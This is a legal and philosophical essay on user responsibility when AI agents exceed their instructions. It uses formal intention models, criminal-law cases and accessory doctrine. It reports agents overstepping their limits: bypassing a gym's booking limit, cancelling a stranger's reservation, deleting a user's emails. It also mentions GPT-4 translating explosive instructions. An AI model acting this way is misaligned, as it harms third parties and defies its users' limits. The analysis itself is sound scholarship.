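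*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes a mathematical definition of intention under which what a person intended can depend on the variables in the model. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the definition implies that the person at the switch intended to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, it implies that the person intended to kill him. The paper suggests that the single variable suits someone who can't imagine the man being hit and surviving.

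This is a reasonable rule of thumb for users too. A harm is part of the means if the user couldn't picture the means without it. By that rule, anyone who asks to overtake people on a waitlist intends to leave them behind. (People ahead sometimes drop out or get into the class, which harms nobody, but the agent can't use the booking system to make that happen.) The user less clearly intends for someone to lose a reservation altogether, because they can easily imagine going ahead of a person who stays on the list. Few people who want a better place in a queue picture those in front being removed from it.

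Khaitovich and Özgün's approach could give users more of an excuse. They describe a citizen who pays her taxes knowing that the monarch always spends the money on ceremonies. She intends only to pay, because she has no control over the spending. A user might similarly claim not to have intended an agent's methods because the agent chose them. This excuse is weaker for users, though, since they can add a line to the prompt or not run the agent. Khaitovich and Özgün leave it to later work to explain how other people's choices affect control.

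### Intention as a calculation

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's basic idea is that you intended an outcome if you would have acted differently had your action made no difference to it. They assume that people choose the action with the highest expected utility (EU), which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up. Let *a* be the action someone took, *a*′ an alternative and *O* an outcome. Leaving out some details, the test is whether

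EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*)

If the alternative would have been at least as good as *a* had *O* been certain either way, then *O* was the reason for choosing *a*.

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and he wants both of them dead. He would still plant it if it could kill only one of them, so testing each death separately implies that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let *O* be a group of outcomes, provided that no smaller group would have been enough to change his mind. If both deaths were going to happen anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intended both.

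Whether someone intends a result also depends on the alternative their choice is compared with. In an example from the literature, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. For someone instructing an AI agent, the obvious alternative is a narrower prompt they could have typed.

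Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say that a person intends a particular outcome only if it is the best one they think possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which an app recommends videos and scores points for viewing time. The app's best possible outcome is a viewer who falls asleep with the app running. The 2018 definition implies that the app intends this, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the viewing it does cause. Ward and colleagues hold outcomes fixed only in the circumstances where the action makes a difference, so under their definition nobody can intend something they believe they can't affect.

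Neither definition counts side effects as intended, even when they are certain. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, describes a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance. He would have done the same if the passengers could have survived, so on these definitions he did not intend their deaths. Ashton adds a test under which he obliquely intended the deaths if their probability is above some high threshold, either given the act or given that the act achieves its purpose. If the bomb has only a 1.5 percent chance of going off, the passengers will probably live. But they are certain to die if he gets his money, so he obliquely intended to kill them.

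### Choosing between two prompts

In an invented example, Maya, Leo and Noor each want a place in a full class. They can type a narrow prompt, "book me in if a place comes up", or a broad one, "get me in, whatever it takes". Each would gain 100 points of satisfaction from getting a place, lose 20 if a stranger lost theirs, and lose 5 from giving the agent a free hand. They all think the narrow prompt has a 40 percent chance of success and the broad prompt 70 percent, but they disagree about why the broad prompt works better.

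- Maya thinks the agent will check for cancellations all night. She also sees a 30 percent chance that it will knock a stranger off the list by accident, which wouldn't help her.
- Leo thinks the extra 30 percentage points come entirely from the agent removing strangers when nothing else has worked.
- Noor thinks 15 of them come from checking all night and 15 from removing strangers.

The broad prompt is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 59 points to Maya and Leo, and 62 to Noor, who expects half as many removals. The narrow prompt is worth 40 to each of them, so they all choose the broad one.

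| Expected value | Maya | Leo | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow prompt | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Broad prompt | 59 | 59 | 62 |
| Broad prompt, if it could not remove anyone | 65 | 35 | 50 |
| Narrow prompt, if the same removals happened anyway | 34 | 64 | 52 |

If the broad prompt couldn't remove anyone, Maya would like it even more, so she did not intend the removals. Leo would switch to the narrow prompt, so he did intend them. The formal test in the last row gives the same answers. If the removals were going to happen anyway, Leo could use the narrow prompt and have the same chance of a place at less cost. Leo intended the removals even though he dislikes hurting a stranger exactly as much as Maya does, so sincere regret doesn't show that someone didn't intend a harm.

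Noor's case is harder. She would still choose the broad prompt if it couldn't remove anyone, by 50 points to 40, so the simple question implies that she didn't intend the removals. But removing strangers is half of what makes the broad prompt work better, and the full definition takes this into account, as it does with Louis's bomb. If the overnight checking and the removals were both going to happen anyway, the narrow prompt would be worth 67 points to her, compared with 62 for the broad one. The narrow prompt would be worth 55 if only the checking were guaranteed, and 52 if only the removals were. She would switch to the narrow prompt only if both were guaranteed, so she intended both.

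*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to software design, treating an outcome as intentional if the software is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. We can apply the same test to a prompt. Leo included "whatever it takes" because of what it lets the agent do to other people, but Maya didn't include it for that reason.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately, by how much an action raised the chance of harm compared with the alternatives, and they reduce it if avoiding the harm would have been costly. The narrow prompt costs less and, in this example, harms nobody, so no reduction applies. Maya and Leo both score 0.3 and Noor scores 0.15. By this measure, Maya is more to blame than Noor, although Noor intended the harm and Maya didn't.

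### The two stages at the gym

When Bird asked the agent to book a class, he intended to get a place, not to break the booking limit. Nothing in the accounts suggests he knew the agent could get round the limit, and he would presumably have made the same request if it couldn't. The case would have been different if he had asked for more early bookings after learning how the agent was getting them.

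The same answer applies even more strongly if the agent cancelled the stranger's reservation before Bird mentioned the waitlist, because Bird was not yet deciding anything about other people's places.

If the cancellation came after he asked, whether he intended it depends largely on how he thought the agent might move him up. He may have wondered whether the gym had a proper way to do it, such as priority for regular members. In that case he would have asked even if the agent had been unable to remove anyone, and he didn't intend the removal. Or he may have just learned about the booking limit and hoped the agent would find another hole in the system. Then he was closer to Leo, at least about pushing other people back. Ashton's test also depends on what would be virtually certain if the request succeeded, which here is that someone would fall behind him, not that anyone would lose their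 reservation.

It also matters that he seems to have asked a question. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) restates Bratman's distinction between desires, which are preferences about how things might be, and intentions, which are commitments to a course of action. Someone who asks whether they can move up a queue plainly wants to move up, but may not have decided to do so.

Bird then told the agent to undo the change, which would have put him back in fourth place. Leo would have had no reason to do that, because he had already decided that a place was worth a stranger's loss. This is some evidence that Bird had not decided the same thing, though it isn't conclusive, since people do change their minds when they see what they have done to somebody.

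### When the harm never crossed the user's mind

All these calculations depend on what the user believed. A user who never thought about other people's reservations had no estimate of the chance that someone would lose one, and had put no value on that loss. Under the formal test, the user still did not intend the harm, because it played no part in the choice. That is correct, but the test does not distinguish between users who could not have guessed the harm, users who should have, and users who deliberately avoided thinking about it.

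Asking the user afterwards doesn't solve this. The question "Would you have typed that if it couldn't hurt anyone?" draws their attention to the harm, perhaps for the first time. Ward and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether changing GPT-4's prompts changed its behaviour. They asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew. One explanation they offer is that GPT-4 had not recognised what the instructions were for until the new sentence mentioned C-4. Another is that it had known all along, and the sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and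 it would have the same limitation with a user.

When judging blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to replace a person's actual beliefs with the ones they should have had. A doctor who didn't read a drug's warning can't use the belief that the drug was safe as a defence. That makes sense for judging carelessness, but not for judging intention. If we worked out what an inattentive user intended from the beliefs a careful user would have had, we would be inventing a decision the inattentive user never made.

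## What the chance of a departure says about the user's state of mind

In two of Aikido's ten test runs on a mock version of the gym's booking site, the agent cancelled another member's reservation. Suppose a user read those results and then typed one of the same prompts, with no wish to hurt anyone but knowing that a stranger had roughly a one in five chance of losing a place. Whether that is enough for fault depends on the level of fault at issue, because each level treats probability differently.

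### Aiming at a long shot

A person can intend a result however small the chance of success. The *Model Penal Code* requires only that causing the result be the person's "conscious object". A man who fires at an enemy from so far away that only one bullet in a thousand would hit has still killed on purpose if his bullet kills the enemy. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Third Draft of Report 2*, part of a project to rewrite the criminal law of Washington, D.C., adds that the person must believe the result is at least possible. So a user who tells an agent to get a rival thrown off a waitlist intends the removal, even if he expects the agent to refuse.

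Under the Code, a purpose that depends on something else happening still counts, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. "If the class is full, take somebody's place" therefore expresses a purpose to take a place, but "take somebody's place if they don't want it any more" doesn't.

Maya and Leo, the gym members, both typed "get me in, whatever it takes" and both saw a 30 percent chance that a stranger would lose a place. Only Leo was counting on the removals if nothing else worked, so only he had a conditional purpose. Maya would have had no such purpose even if the chance had been 60 percent.

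### How certain is certain enough

The odds matter for a user like Maya, who isn't aiming at the harm, because under the Code she causes a result knowingly only if she is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow.

English judges took almost forty years to settle on a similar standard for murder. The House of Lords reviewed the history in *R v. Woollin* (1998). In 1960 the Lords had restored the murder conviction of a man who drove off with a policeman clinging to his car. They ruled that he only had to foresee death or serious injury as likely, and that he was deemed to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would. Parliament abolished the second part of that ruling in 1967, so courts must now consider what the accused actually had in mind. In 1974 three of five judges in the Lords upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burnt down a rival's house and killed the rival's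 children, but they disagreed on the test. One required her to have foreseen a high probability of death or serious injury, another a probability, and the third a serious risk.

Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find intent if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Lord Steyn held that the phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and that the jury should have considered whether Woollin saw serious injury as a virtual certainty. Lawyers use the term oblique intent when a person sees a result as virtually certain but doesn't aim at it.

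Steyn accepted that under this test, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, for example, might escape a murder conviction, because he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Steyn thought this tolerable because the terrorist would still be guilty of manslaughter and could get a life sentence. He also warned that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law, so a court trying a computer offence might not follow *Woollin* exactly.

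Neither "practically certain" nor "virtually certain" has a numerical definition. A one-in-five chance is clearly too low. The agent broke the booking limit in nine of Aikido's ten runs, and even that rate is probably too low, since few people would call something virtually certain if it fails to happen one time in ten. A user who foresees only that an agent might well harm someone, and doesn't want it to, does not intend the harm under English or American criminal law.

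### Accepting a possible result

The user may well have been reckless, which under the Code requires only that they consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. Whether the user was reckless often decides the case, because the Code makes recklessness sufficient when a criminal statute doesn't name a level of fault.

"Substantial" has no fixed number either, and the reason for taking a risk matters as well as its size. Playing Russian roulette with a friend is reckless at a one-in-six chance of death, but a surgeon may properly take a higher risk to save a patient who would otherwise die. A one percent chance of wiping a clinic's appointment records seems far too high a risk to take to save ten minutes' typing.

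Many countries outside the English-speaking world classify these states of mind differently. They recognise *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent in which a person sees a result as possible and accepts it. Under the Swiss Criminal Code, for example, people act wilfully if they regard the offence as possible and accept that it may happen. Someone who sees the same danger but trusts that it won't happen is only negligent.

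Suppose two users give an agent the same instructions, and each sees a 20 percent chance that it will remove a stranger from a list. The first goes ahead because they don't mind if the stranger is removed, while the second goes ahead because they think the agent will probably do as it was told. An American court could find both users reckless. A Swiss court could find that the first acted with intent and the second only with negligence.

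International criminal law has used both approaches. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty that protects civilians in wartime covers anyone who, without being certain of a result, "accepts the possibility of it happening". The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed the commentary, and Coco thinks the general could be guilty of attacking civilians under that approach. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which would be much harder to prove against him.

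A test of acceptance is hard to apply because nobody can see whether a user accepted a risk. Most people who type a prompt don't pause to accept or reject anything, and afterwards they will remember having trusted the agent. Courts therefore have to infer acceptance partly from how likely the departure was. A user's claim to have trusted the agent is easy to believe if the risk was one in a thousand but hard to believe if it was one in two, especially if the user did nothing to reduce it.

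### One in a thousand, five thousand times

A small risk can grow large if the user keeps running it. If an agent harms somebody with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harm in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that a single run goes well, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that they all do. Let *p* be 0.001, an invented figure:

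| Runs | Chance of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

Five thousand runs is not a lot for software. An agent that checks for a free place in a class every five minutes reaches that number in less than 18 days.

A user who has done this calculation knows, in the everyday sense, that harm will occur. They can be surer of it than of most things they claim to know. A prosecutor could add that the *Model Penal Code* defines "conduct" to include a series of acts where that is relevant. The user's conduct might then be all 5,000 runs, which together are practically certain to harm someone.

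However, a criminal charge usually concerns a particular harm to a particular person. A stranger lost a place because of run number 3,017, but when the user started that run, the chance that it would hurt anyone was one in a thousand, and the person hurt could have been anybody.

American tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, has had to deal with this because many ordinary businesses are in the same position. Under the first section of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, a person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or know that it is substantially certain to result. Read literally, this covers a railway company, which can be sure that its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife manufacturer, which can be sure that customers will cut themselves. According to the official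 comments, these companies don't intend the injuries, and the substantial-certainty test should be limited to cases where the defendant knows that one identifiable person, or one of a few people in the same place, will be harmed.

Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, gave the fullest defence of this distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A builder who starts a large project may know from past figures that some workers will die, and we don't ordinarily think it wrong to go ahead if the site is as safe as it reasonably can be. But it would be monstrous to carry on knowing that the next load of concrete will crush a man below. Simons argued that a person who runs a justified risk doesn't become a knowing wrongdoer just by running it many times or on a larger scale.

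The arithmetic supports him on this point. If each run brings some benefit and a small expected harm, then 5,000 runs bring 5,000 times as much of both, so all the runs were worth the risk if one was. If one was not, the user has taken 5,000 unjustified risks and can be faulted for that without calling any of them intentional.

Repetition does make taking care more worthwhile. Adding "never change anyone else's booking" to a prompt takes a few seconds. That might seem hardly worth the trouble for a single run with a one in a thousand risk, but the same instruction can protect people on all 5,000 runs. A user who knows the risk and the number of runs and still leaves the instruction out is easier to call reckless than one who ran the agent once.

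The comments' exception for small groups is awkward for a user like Bird. A railway's future victims are scattered over a country and many years, but the people at risk from an agent watching one gym class are the dozen or so on its waitlist. If the user knows that the agent will sooner or later remove one of them, the harm is close to the kind of case that the *Restatement* would treat as intended. It would not be if the same 5,000 runs were spread over shops, airlines and restaurants. The distinction makes some sense, because a user who can list the people in danger can also do something for them, such as pausing the agent when the class fills up. It still looks arbitrary from the victim's side, since losing a place is just as annoying either way.

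None of this applies to Bird's own case as he tells it, because he set his agent a task, sent it a few messages, and had no failure rate to multiply.

### What the user noticed

Knowledge and recklessness both depend on what the user was actually aware of, and the best evidence of that is often what had already gone wrong. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, draws on the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller. She and her husband owned two huge dogs, which killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. People had told Knoller that the dogs had killed livestock and advised her to muzzle them. About 30 times, the dogs had threatened people or other animals or got out of control. She admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them, yet she walked them through the building without muzzles.

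A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the courts then disagreed about what risk she had to have foreseen. The trial judge thought the conviction required her to have known of a high probability that someone would die. An appeal court thought it enough that she had disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court held that she had to have known she was endangering another person's life, but did not have to have thought death probable.

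A defendant who was warned of a danger isn't always convicted. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the design flaw and ignored the danger to save money. The jury acquitted the company.

A user who has seen an agent overstep has been warned, as a dog owner is by earlier attacks, but what the user should expect next depends on what the agent did. Knoller's dogs had already attacked people and animals, so a fatal attack was the same kind of behavior. If an agent has sent too many emails, its owner has reason to expect more emails, but not deletions from a stranger's account. Bird's early bookings are an intermediate case. The agent had ignored one of the booking system's rules, which suggests that it might ignore others, but it had not yet taken anything from a named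 person.

After an agent has worked well for a while, its user can sincerely stop worrying about a risk that should still worry them. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent started deleting her emails, had watched the same routine work for weeks on a small inbox. If she had stopped thinking about the risk, she wasn't consciously disregarding it, even though she knew more about misbehaving AI than almost anyone.

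Published failure rates are evidence of what a user knew only if the user read them. Even a user who read the AuthorizationBench results would have learned that agents sometimes overstep, but not how often to expect it when an agent books a gym class. Warnings from a developer or a government agency have the same limits. They matter most when they describe the harm that later happened and the user can be shown to have seen them, for example because the user clicked past one.

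Coco asks how much technical knowledge we should expect of users. One could require them to understand how the system works and how it will behave in various situations. A less demanding test is whether they knew what effects to expect in the setting where they used it. Knoller, similarly, didn't need to know anything about canine psychology. The less demanding test seems much fairer to people who use agents at home.

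### Not wanting to know

Some users will deliberately avoid finding out how likely an agent is to depart from its instructions. Courts call this wilful blindness, which Just Security describes as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. The doctrine stops people from escaping a charge that requires knowledge by choosing not to know, as when a courier avoids asking what is in a suitcase.

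The *Model Penal Code* addresses the same problem, but its test does not depend on why the person failed to look. If an offence requires knowledge that some fact exists, awareness of a high probability that it exists is enough, unless the person actually believed that it did not. A courier who sincerely thinks the suitcase holds clothes therefore lacks the required knowledge, however unreasonable the belief.

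The Code requires less certainty for knowledge of an existing fact than for knowledge of a future result, and this difference matters a lot for users of AI agents. Suppose an agent keeps getting its user into full classes, and the user suspects that it is deleting other people's reservations. He turns off its activity reports to avoid reading about it, and lets it carry on. Whether the agent has been deleting reservations is an existing fact, and he is aware of a high probability of it, so the Code treats him as knowing it. Whether it will delete another one tomorrow is a result of his conduct, and the Code treats him as knowing that only if he is practically certain of it. But if he as good as knows that this is how the agent gets places, he also knows that it will delete another reservation the next time a class is full.

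Most users who skip their agent's logs do so because the logs are long and dull. This is at worst careless, unless the user suspected what was in them.

### Two programs that acted at random

Two cases from a decade ago tested how the authorities would treat someone whose software did something illegal, or apparently illegal, by chance. The programs had no goals and chose their actions more or less at random, so they weren't AI agents in today's sense, but they make the role of chance easier to see.

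In 2014 the Swiss-based artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, set up a program to buy things on the darknet, a hidden part of the internet with many illegal markets. The program, called the Random Darknet Shopper, had a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoins and chose its purchases at random, according to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping, including drugs, master keys and stash can* (2015). The purchases, which were shown at a gallery in St. Gallen, included counterfeit trainers, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

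On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor seized the program and everything it had bought. The prosecutor said this was to protect other people from the drugs by destroying them. Three months later the prosecutor returned everything except the ecstasy, which had tested positive for MDMA. Dazed's *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* reports that the artists announced they and the program had been "cleared of all charges", although according to Vice nobody had charged them.

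The case didn't settle whether the artists had intended to buy drugs. It also didn't settle whether a robot can commit a crime, though people often retell it as a story about that question. According to the artists, quoted in Vice, the prosecutor dropped the case because possessing the ecstasy was a reasonable way to start a public debate, and the public interest in that debate justified exhibiting it. Those reasons concern what the artists did after the pills arrived. By then there was no doubt about their state of mind, since they put the pills on display and Next Nature (2015) quotes them describing the package in detail.

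The artists chose the market where the program shopped, but they didn't pick the pills, and in any given week it might have bought trainers instead. Suppose a fifth of the things it could afford were drugs (an invented figure). Over the 12 purchases that Next Nature counts, the chance of buying drugs at least once would have been 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 percent. That is perhaps too low for practical certainty, but it is high enough for recklessness, and for *dolus eventualis* if the artists accepted the possibility. If they hoped for drugs because it would make a better exhibition, they acted with purpose, and the odds would hardly matter.

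In the Dutch case, police questioned Jeffry van der Goot, a software developer, in early 2015 because a Twitter bot in his name had posted "I seriously want to kill people". According to Tech Monitor, a student known as Wxcafe had written the bot for him, and it made new sentences out of random pieces of his old tweets. Van der Goot said the bot had been replying to another bot. Motherboard reports that the police asked him to remove the account and that he complied. He said he was apparently responsible for what the bot said, because it used his name and his words.

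The police visit doesn't establish that. Officers who see a death threat have to find out whether somebody means it. They asked van der Goot to take the bot down to prevent another threat, which didn't require them to conclude that he had intended anything.

Van der Goot would have had a good defence if the case had gone further. Dutch courts find conditional intent (their version of *dolus eventualis*) when someone knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result. One court applied this to a person who tweeted threats within months of the 2011 mass shooting in Alphen aan den Rijn, finding that the person had accepted the chance that random readers would see them. That person had written the threats, whereas Van der Goot had set up a toy bot that shuffled old sentences, and each tweet had only a tiny chance of coming out as a threat. Over thousands of tweets, a threat was likely to appear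 eventually, though this probably never occurred to him. After the police called, it would have been much harder to believe that he hadn't noticed the risk, which may be why he didn't leave the bot running.

### When nobody knows the odds

One objection is that users don't know *p*. The artists could have counted the listings on the darknet market, but someone who gives an agent a new task can't look up how often it will go wrong, and the figure may change with the next update to the model. Just Security notes that this unpredictability arguably shields the developers of AI models from charges that require knowledge, and users know less than developers do.

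The objection is a good one where knowledge is concerned, even for a user who runs an agent thousands of times. Suppose the user thinks there is an even chance that the booking site has a flaw the agent would exploit once in every thousand runs, and an even chance that it has no flaw at all. Over 5,000 runs, the chance of harm is 99.3 percent if the flaw exists and zero if it doesn't, so the overall chance is just under 50 percent. Putting the average risk of 0.0005 per run into the formula would give 92 percent, which is wrong because the formula treats the runs as independent, when they all depend on whether the flaw exists. If the user knew the flaw existed, enough runs would make harm nearly certain, but while its existence is in doubt, no number of runs can raise the chance above 50 percent.

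Not knowing the odds is a much weaker reply to a charge of recklessness, which only requires that the person noticed a serious risk and took it without a good enough reason. A drunk driver can't say what the chance of a crash is, and Knoller had no estimate of how likely her dogs were to kill. Not knowing can even count against users, since someone who has no idea what an agent will do in other people's accounts has a reason to try it somewhere harmless first.

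The risk they noticed has to be more definite than a feeling that AI sometimes does strange things. Almost everyone has that feeling, so if it were enough, almost every user would be reckless about whatever their agent did. Bird couldn't have put a number on the danger to the person at the top of the waitlist, but he didn't have to. He would have been aware of the relevant risk if, after seeing the agent get round the booking limit, he thought it might treat other members' places the same way. The published accounts don't show whether he did.

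## Crimes by someone who goes beyond what was asked

In English law, someone who encourages or helps with a crime is an accessory, and is guilty of the same crime as the person who carries it out. This rule is harder to apply when that person commits a different crime from the one the accessory had in mind, a problem English judges had to deal with as early as 1573.

### The poisoned apple

John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry another woman. He asked Alexander Archer for advice, and Archer recommended poison and bought it for him. According to the law report that Crofts quotes in *The Poisoned Apple of Malice*, Saunders gave his wife the poison in a roasted apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their daughter Eleanor, who was about three. Saunders told his wife that apples weren't good for small children, but he didn't take the apple away because he feared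 arousing suspicion. His wife recovered, but Eleanor died.

Saunders was guilty of murdering his daughter Eleanor, although he had never wanted to hurt her. His wife, who gave her the apple, was innocent because she didn't know it was poisoned. The judges concluded that Archer was not an accessory to Eleanor's murder because he had agreed only to the killing of the wife. Later writers thought it mattered that Saunders was in the room. He saw the plan going wrong and didn't stop it, and Archer had no part in that decision.

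Edmund Plowden, who reported the case, compared it with ordering someone to burn down a house. If the fire spreads to the house next door, the person who gave the order is an accessory to both burnings. If the arsonist knowingly burns a different house instead, he isn't. The cancellation at Andrew Bird's gym falls somewhere between the two. The agent chose it as a separate step, but took that step to get Bird what he wanted, like an arsonist who burns a neighbour's shed to reach the house. (Bird, of course, hadn't asked for a fire.)

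According to a summary of *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, the judges also held that someone who orders a killing is not an accessory if they expressly forbid it in time, but that private repentance isn't enough. Summer Yue's "STOP OPENCLAW" was clearly an express order to stop. Bird's order to put the stranger back was too late to count as a withdrawal because it came after the cancellation.

### Probable consequences

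In 1762 the judge Michael Foster turned cases like these into two rules, both quoted in the UK Supreme Court's decision *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016). Under the first, if the person who commits the crime does in substance what someone asked, varying only the time, place or manner, the person who asked is an accessory. If he knowingly commits a different kind of crime instead, he "will stand single in that offence". Under the second, if he goes further than the request, the person who made it is also guilty of any further crime that was a probable consequence. In Foster's example, A advises B to rob C, and B kills C when C resists. A is an accessory to murder, even if he never meant anyone to die.

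Lawyers call this the natural and probable consequences rule. Its test is what was likely to happen, whether or not A thought of it.

According to Hughes and Toulson, English judges gave up the earlier rule during the nineteenth century. In 1831 two men went out at night with carts to steal apples, and when a watchman caught them, one beat him badly with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to acquit the other man of the attack unless the two had set out with a shared purpose of using extreme violence against anyone who tried to stop them.

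The law became harsher again in 1984, when judges in London decided an appeal from Hong Kong, *Chan Wing-Siu*. They held that someone who joins in one crime is guilty of a second crime by his partner if he foresaw it as a possibility, even if he didn't intend it. The accessory now had to have foreseen the second crime himself, which Foster's rule didn't require, but the crime no longer had to be probable.

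Lord Steyn, who later wrote the leading judgment in *Woollin*, defended the 1984 rule by arguing that joint crimes "only too readily escalate". Another judge argued that an accessory has time to think before setting out, unlike a robber who faces a security guard and must decide in a moment.

### Why England and California drew back

Ameen Jogee and Mohammed Hirsi spent an evening in 2011 drinking and taking drugs, then went to a woman's house in Leicester in the small hours. Hirsi took a knife from her kitchen and stabbed her partner to death while Jogee was at the front door, shouting encouragement and waving a bottle. The jury convicted Jogee of murder after the trial judge told them he was guilty if he took part in the attack and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm.

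The Supreme Court decided that the law took a "wrong turn" in 1984. A jury may normally infer intent from foresight, but the 1984 rule treated foresight as a substitute for intent. The rule also required less of the accessory than of the killer, who is guilty of murder only if he intends at least serious injury. The judges saw no evidence that the older law had failed to protect the public, since someone who joins a violent attack that ends in death is usually guilty of manslaughter anyway. At a retrial, a jury acquitted Jogee of murder and convicted him of manslaughter.

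Hughes and Toulson give a "homely example" in which you encourage a friend to borrow a stranger's bicycle without asking and return it afterwards, but he keeps it. Your friend is guilty of theft, but you are guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking, because you never encouraged him to keep it.

Foresight can still count heavily against an accessory. Bank robbers who carry guns may hope not to use them, but a jury can infer that they all intended to shoot if anyone resisted. An accessory also needn't know exactly what form the crime will take. In one Northern Irish case, a man who guided a car of terrorists to a country inn knew that they planned a violent attack, and he was guilty of what they did though he didn't know whether they would use guns or explosives. But an accessory must know the facts that make the act criminal. Two solicitors who handled the sale of a house escaped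 conviction because they didn't know that their client had already taken an illegal extra £250 from the buyer.

*The Demise of "Parasitic Accessorial Liability"* (2016) disputes the judges' version of history in *Jogee* and describes the decision as law reform rather than the correction of a mistake. The High Court of Australia refused to follow *Jogee* later the same year. Victoria, Bird's home state, already had a statute under which a person who intentionally encourages or directs one offence can be guilty of another if they were aware that it would probably follow.

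California kept Foster's approach for longer. Liu (2020) explains in *People v. Gentile* that its courts ask whether a reasonable person in the accomplice's position would have foreseen the further crime. Joseph Gentile told police that he had punched a man several times, and that his ex-wife had then beaten the man with what Gentile thought was a sledgehammer. The man died. One of the prosecution's theories was that Gentile had helped with an armed assault, and that death was its natural and probable consequence. On that theory, the jury could convict him of murder without finding that he had intended or even thought about a death.

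In 2014, California's Supreme Court ruled that the theory could not be used to convict someone of premeditated murder. The judges reasoned that premeditation is so personal a state of mind that it made little sense to punish one person for another's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1437* (2018) went further by requiring almost everyone convicted of murder to have had the necessary state of mind themselves, with an exception for some deaths during serious felonies such as robbery. Its stated reason was that people should be punished according to their "own level of individual culpability". The legislature also wanted to reduce prison overcrowding, which has nothing to do with intent. The act concerned only murder, so someone in California who helps with a burglary can still be guilty of a foreseeable assault that another person commits during it.

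### The wrong victim

German courts considered a different kind of mistake. In 1858 a timber merchant named Rosahl promised a labourer, Rose, a reward for killing a carpenter named Schliebe. Rose lay in wait at dusk, mistook a schoolboy named Harnisch for Schliebe, and shot him. In 1859 the highest Prussian court held that Rose was guilty of murder, because he had meant to kill the person in front of him, and that Rosahl was guilty of instigating it.

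The legal scholar Karl Binding objected that this reasoning could make Rosahl liable for any number of deaths. If Rose had noticed his mistake, waited for the next man and shot the wrong person again, Rosahl would apparently have been guilty of instigating that killing too, and every further one until Rose found the right victim.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced almost the same facts in 1990. A farmer had hired a man to kill his son in a stable. The man instead shot a neighbour who resembled the son and entered the dark stable much as the son usually did. The court upheld the father's liability for instigating murder because such a mix-up was foreseeable from ordinary experience. This partly answers Binding's objection, since a series of further killings would be much harder to foresee than one mistaken killing.

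When the person who carries out a crime deliberately goes further than the instigator intended, German lawyers call it an excess, and the instigator isn't liable for the extra part. Someone who persuades a friend to commit a theft is not guilty of robbery if the friend decides to threaten the owner with a knife.

Rosahl was guilty of a death he hadn't asked for and Archer wasn't. The difference is that Rose thought he was carrying out his instructions, whereas Saunders knew that the apple had gone to the wrong person. The same distinction is useful for AI agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a rival's account. If the agent confuses two similar usernames and deletes someone else's account, the mistake shouldn't reduce the user's responsibility. If it deletes the right account and then decides to delete the rival's friends' accounts as well, the user has a much better argument that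 the extra deletions were an excess.

The *Model Penal Code* deals with both problems in section 2.03. If a crime requires someone to cause a result purposely or knowingly, and the actual result differs from the one they had in mind, they can still be guilty if the only difference is that another person or piece of property was harmed, or that the planned harm would have been worse. They can also be guilty if the harm is of the same kind as the one planned and is not "too remote or accidental" to have a fair bearing on their guilt.

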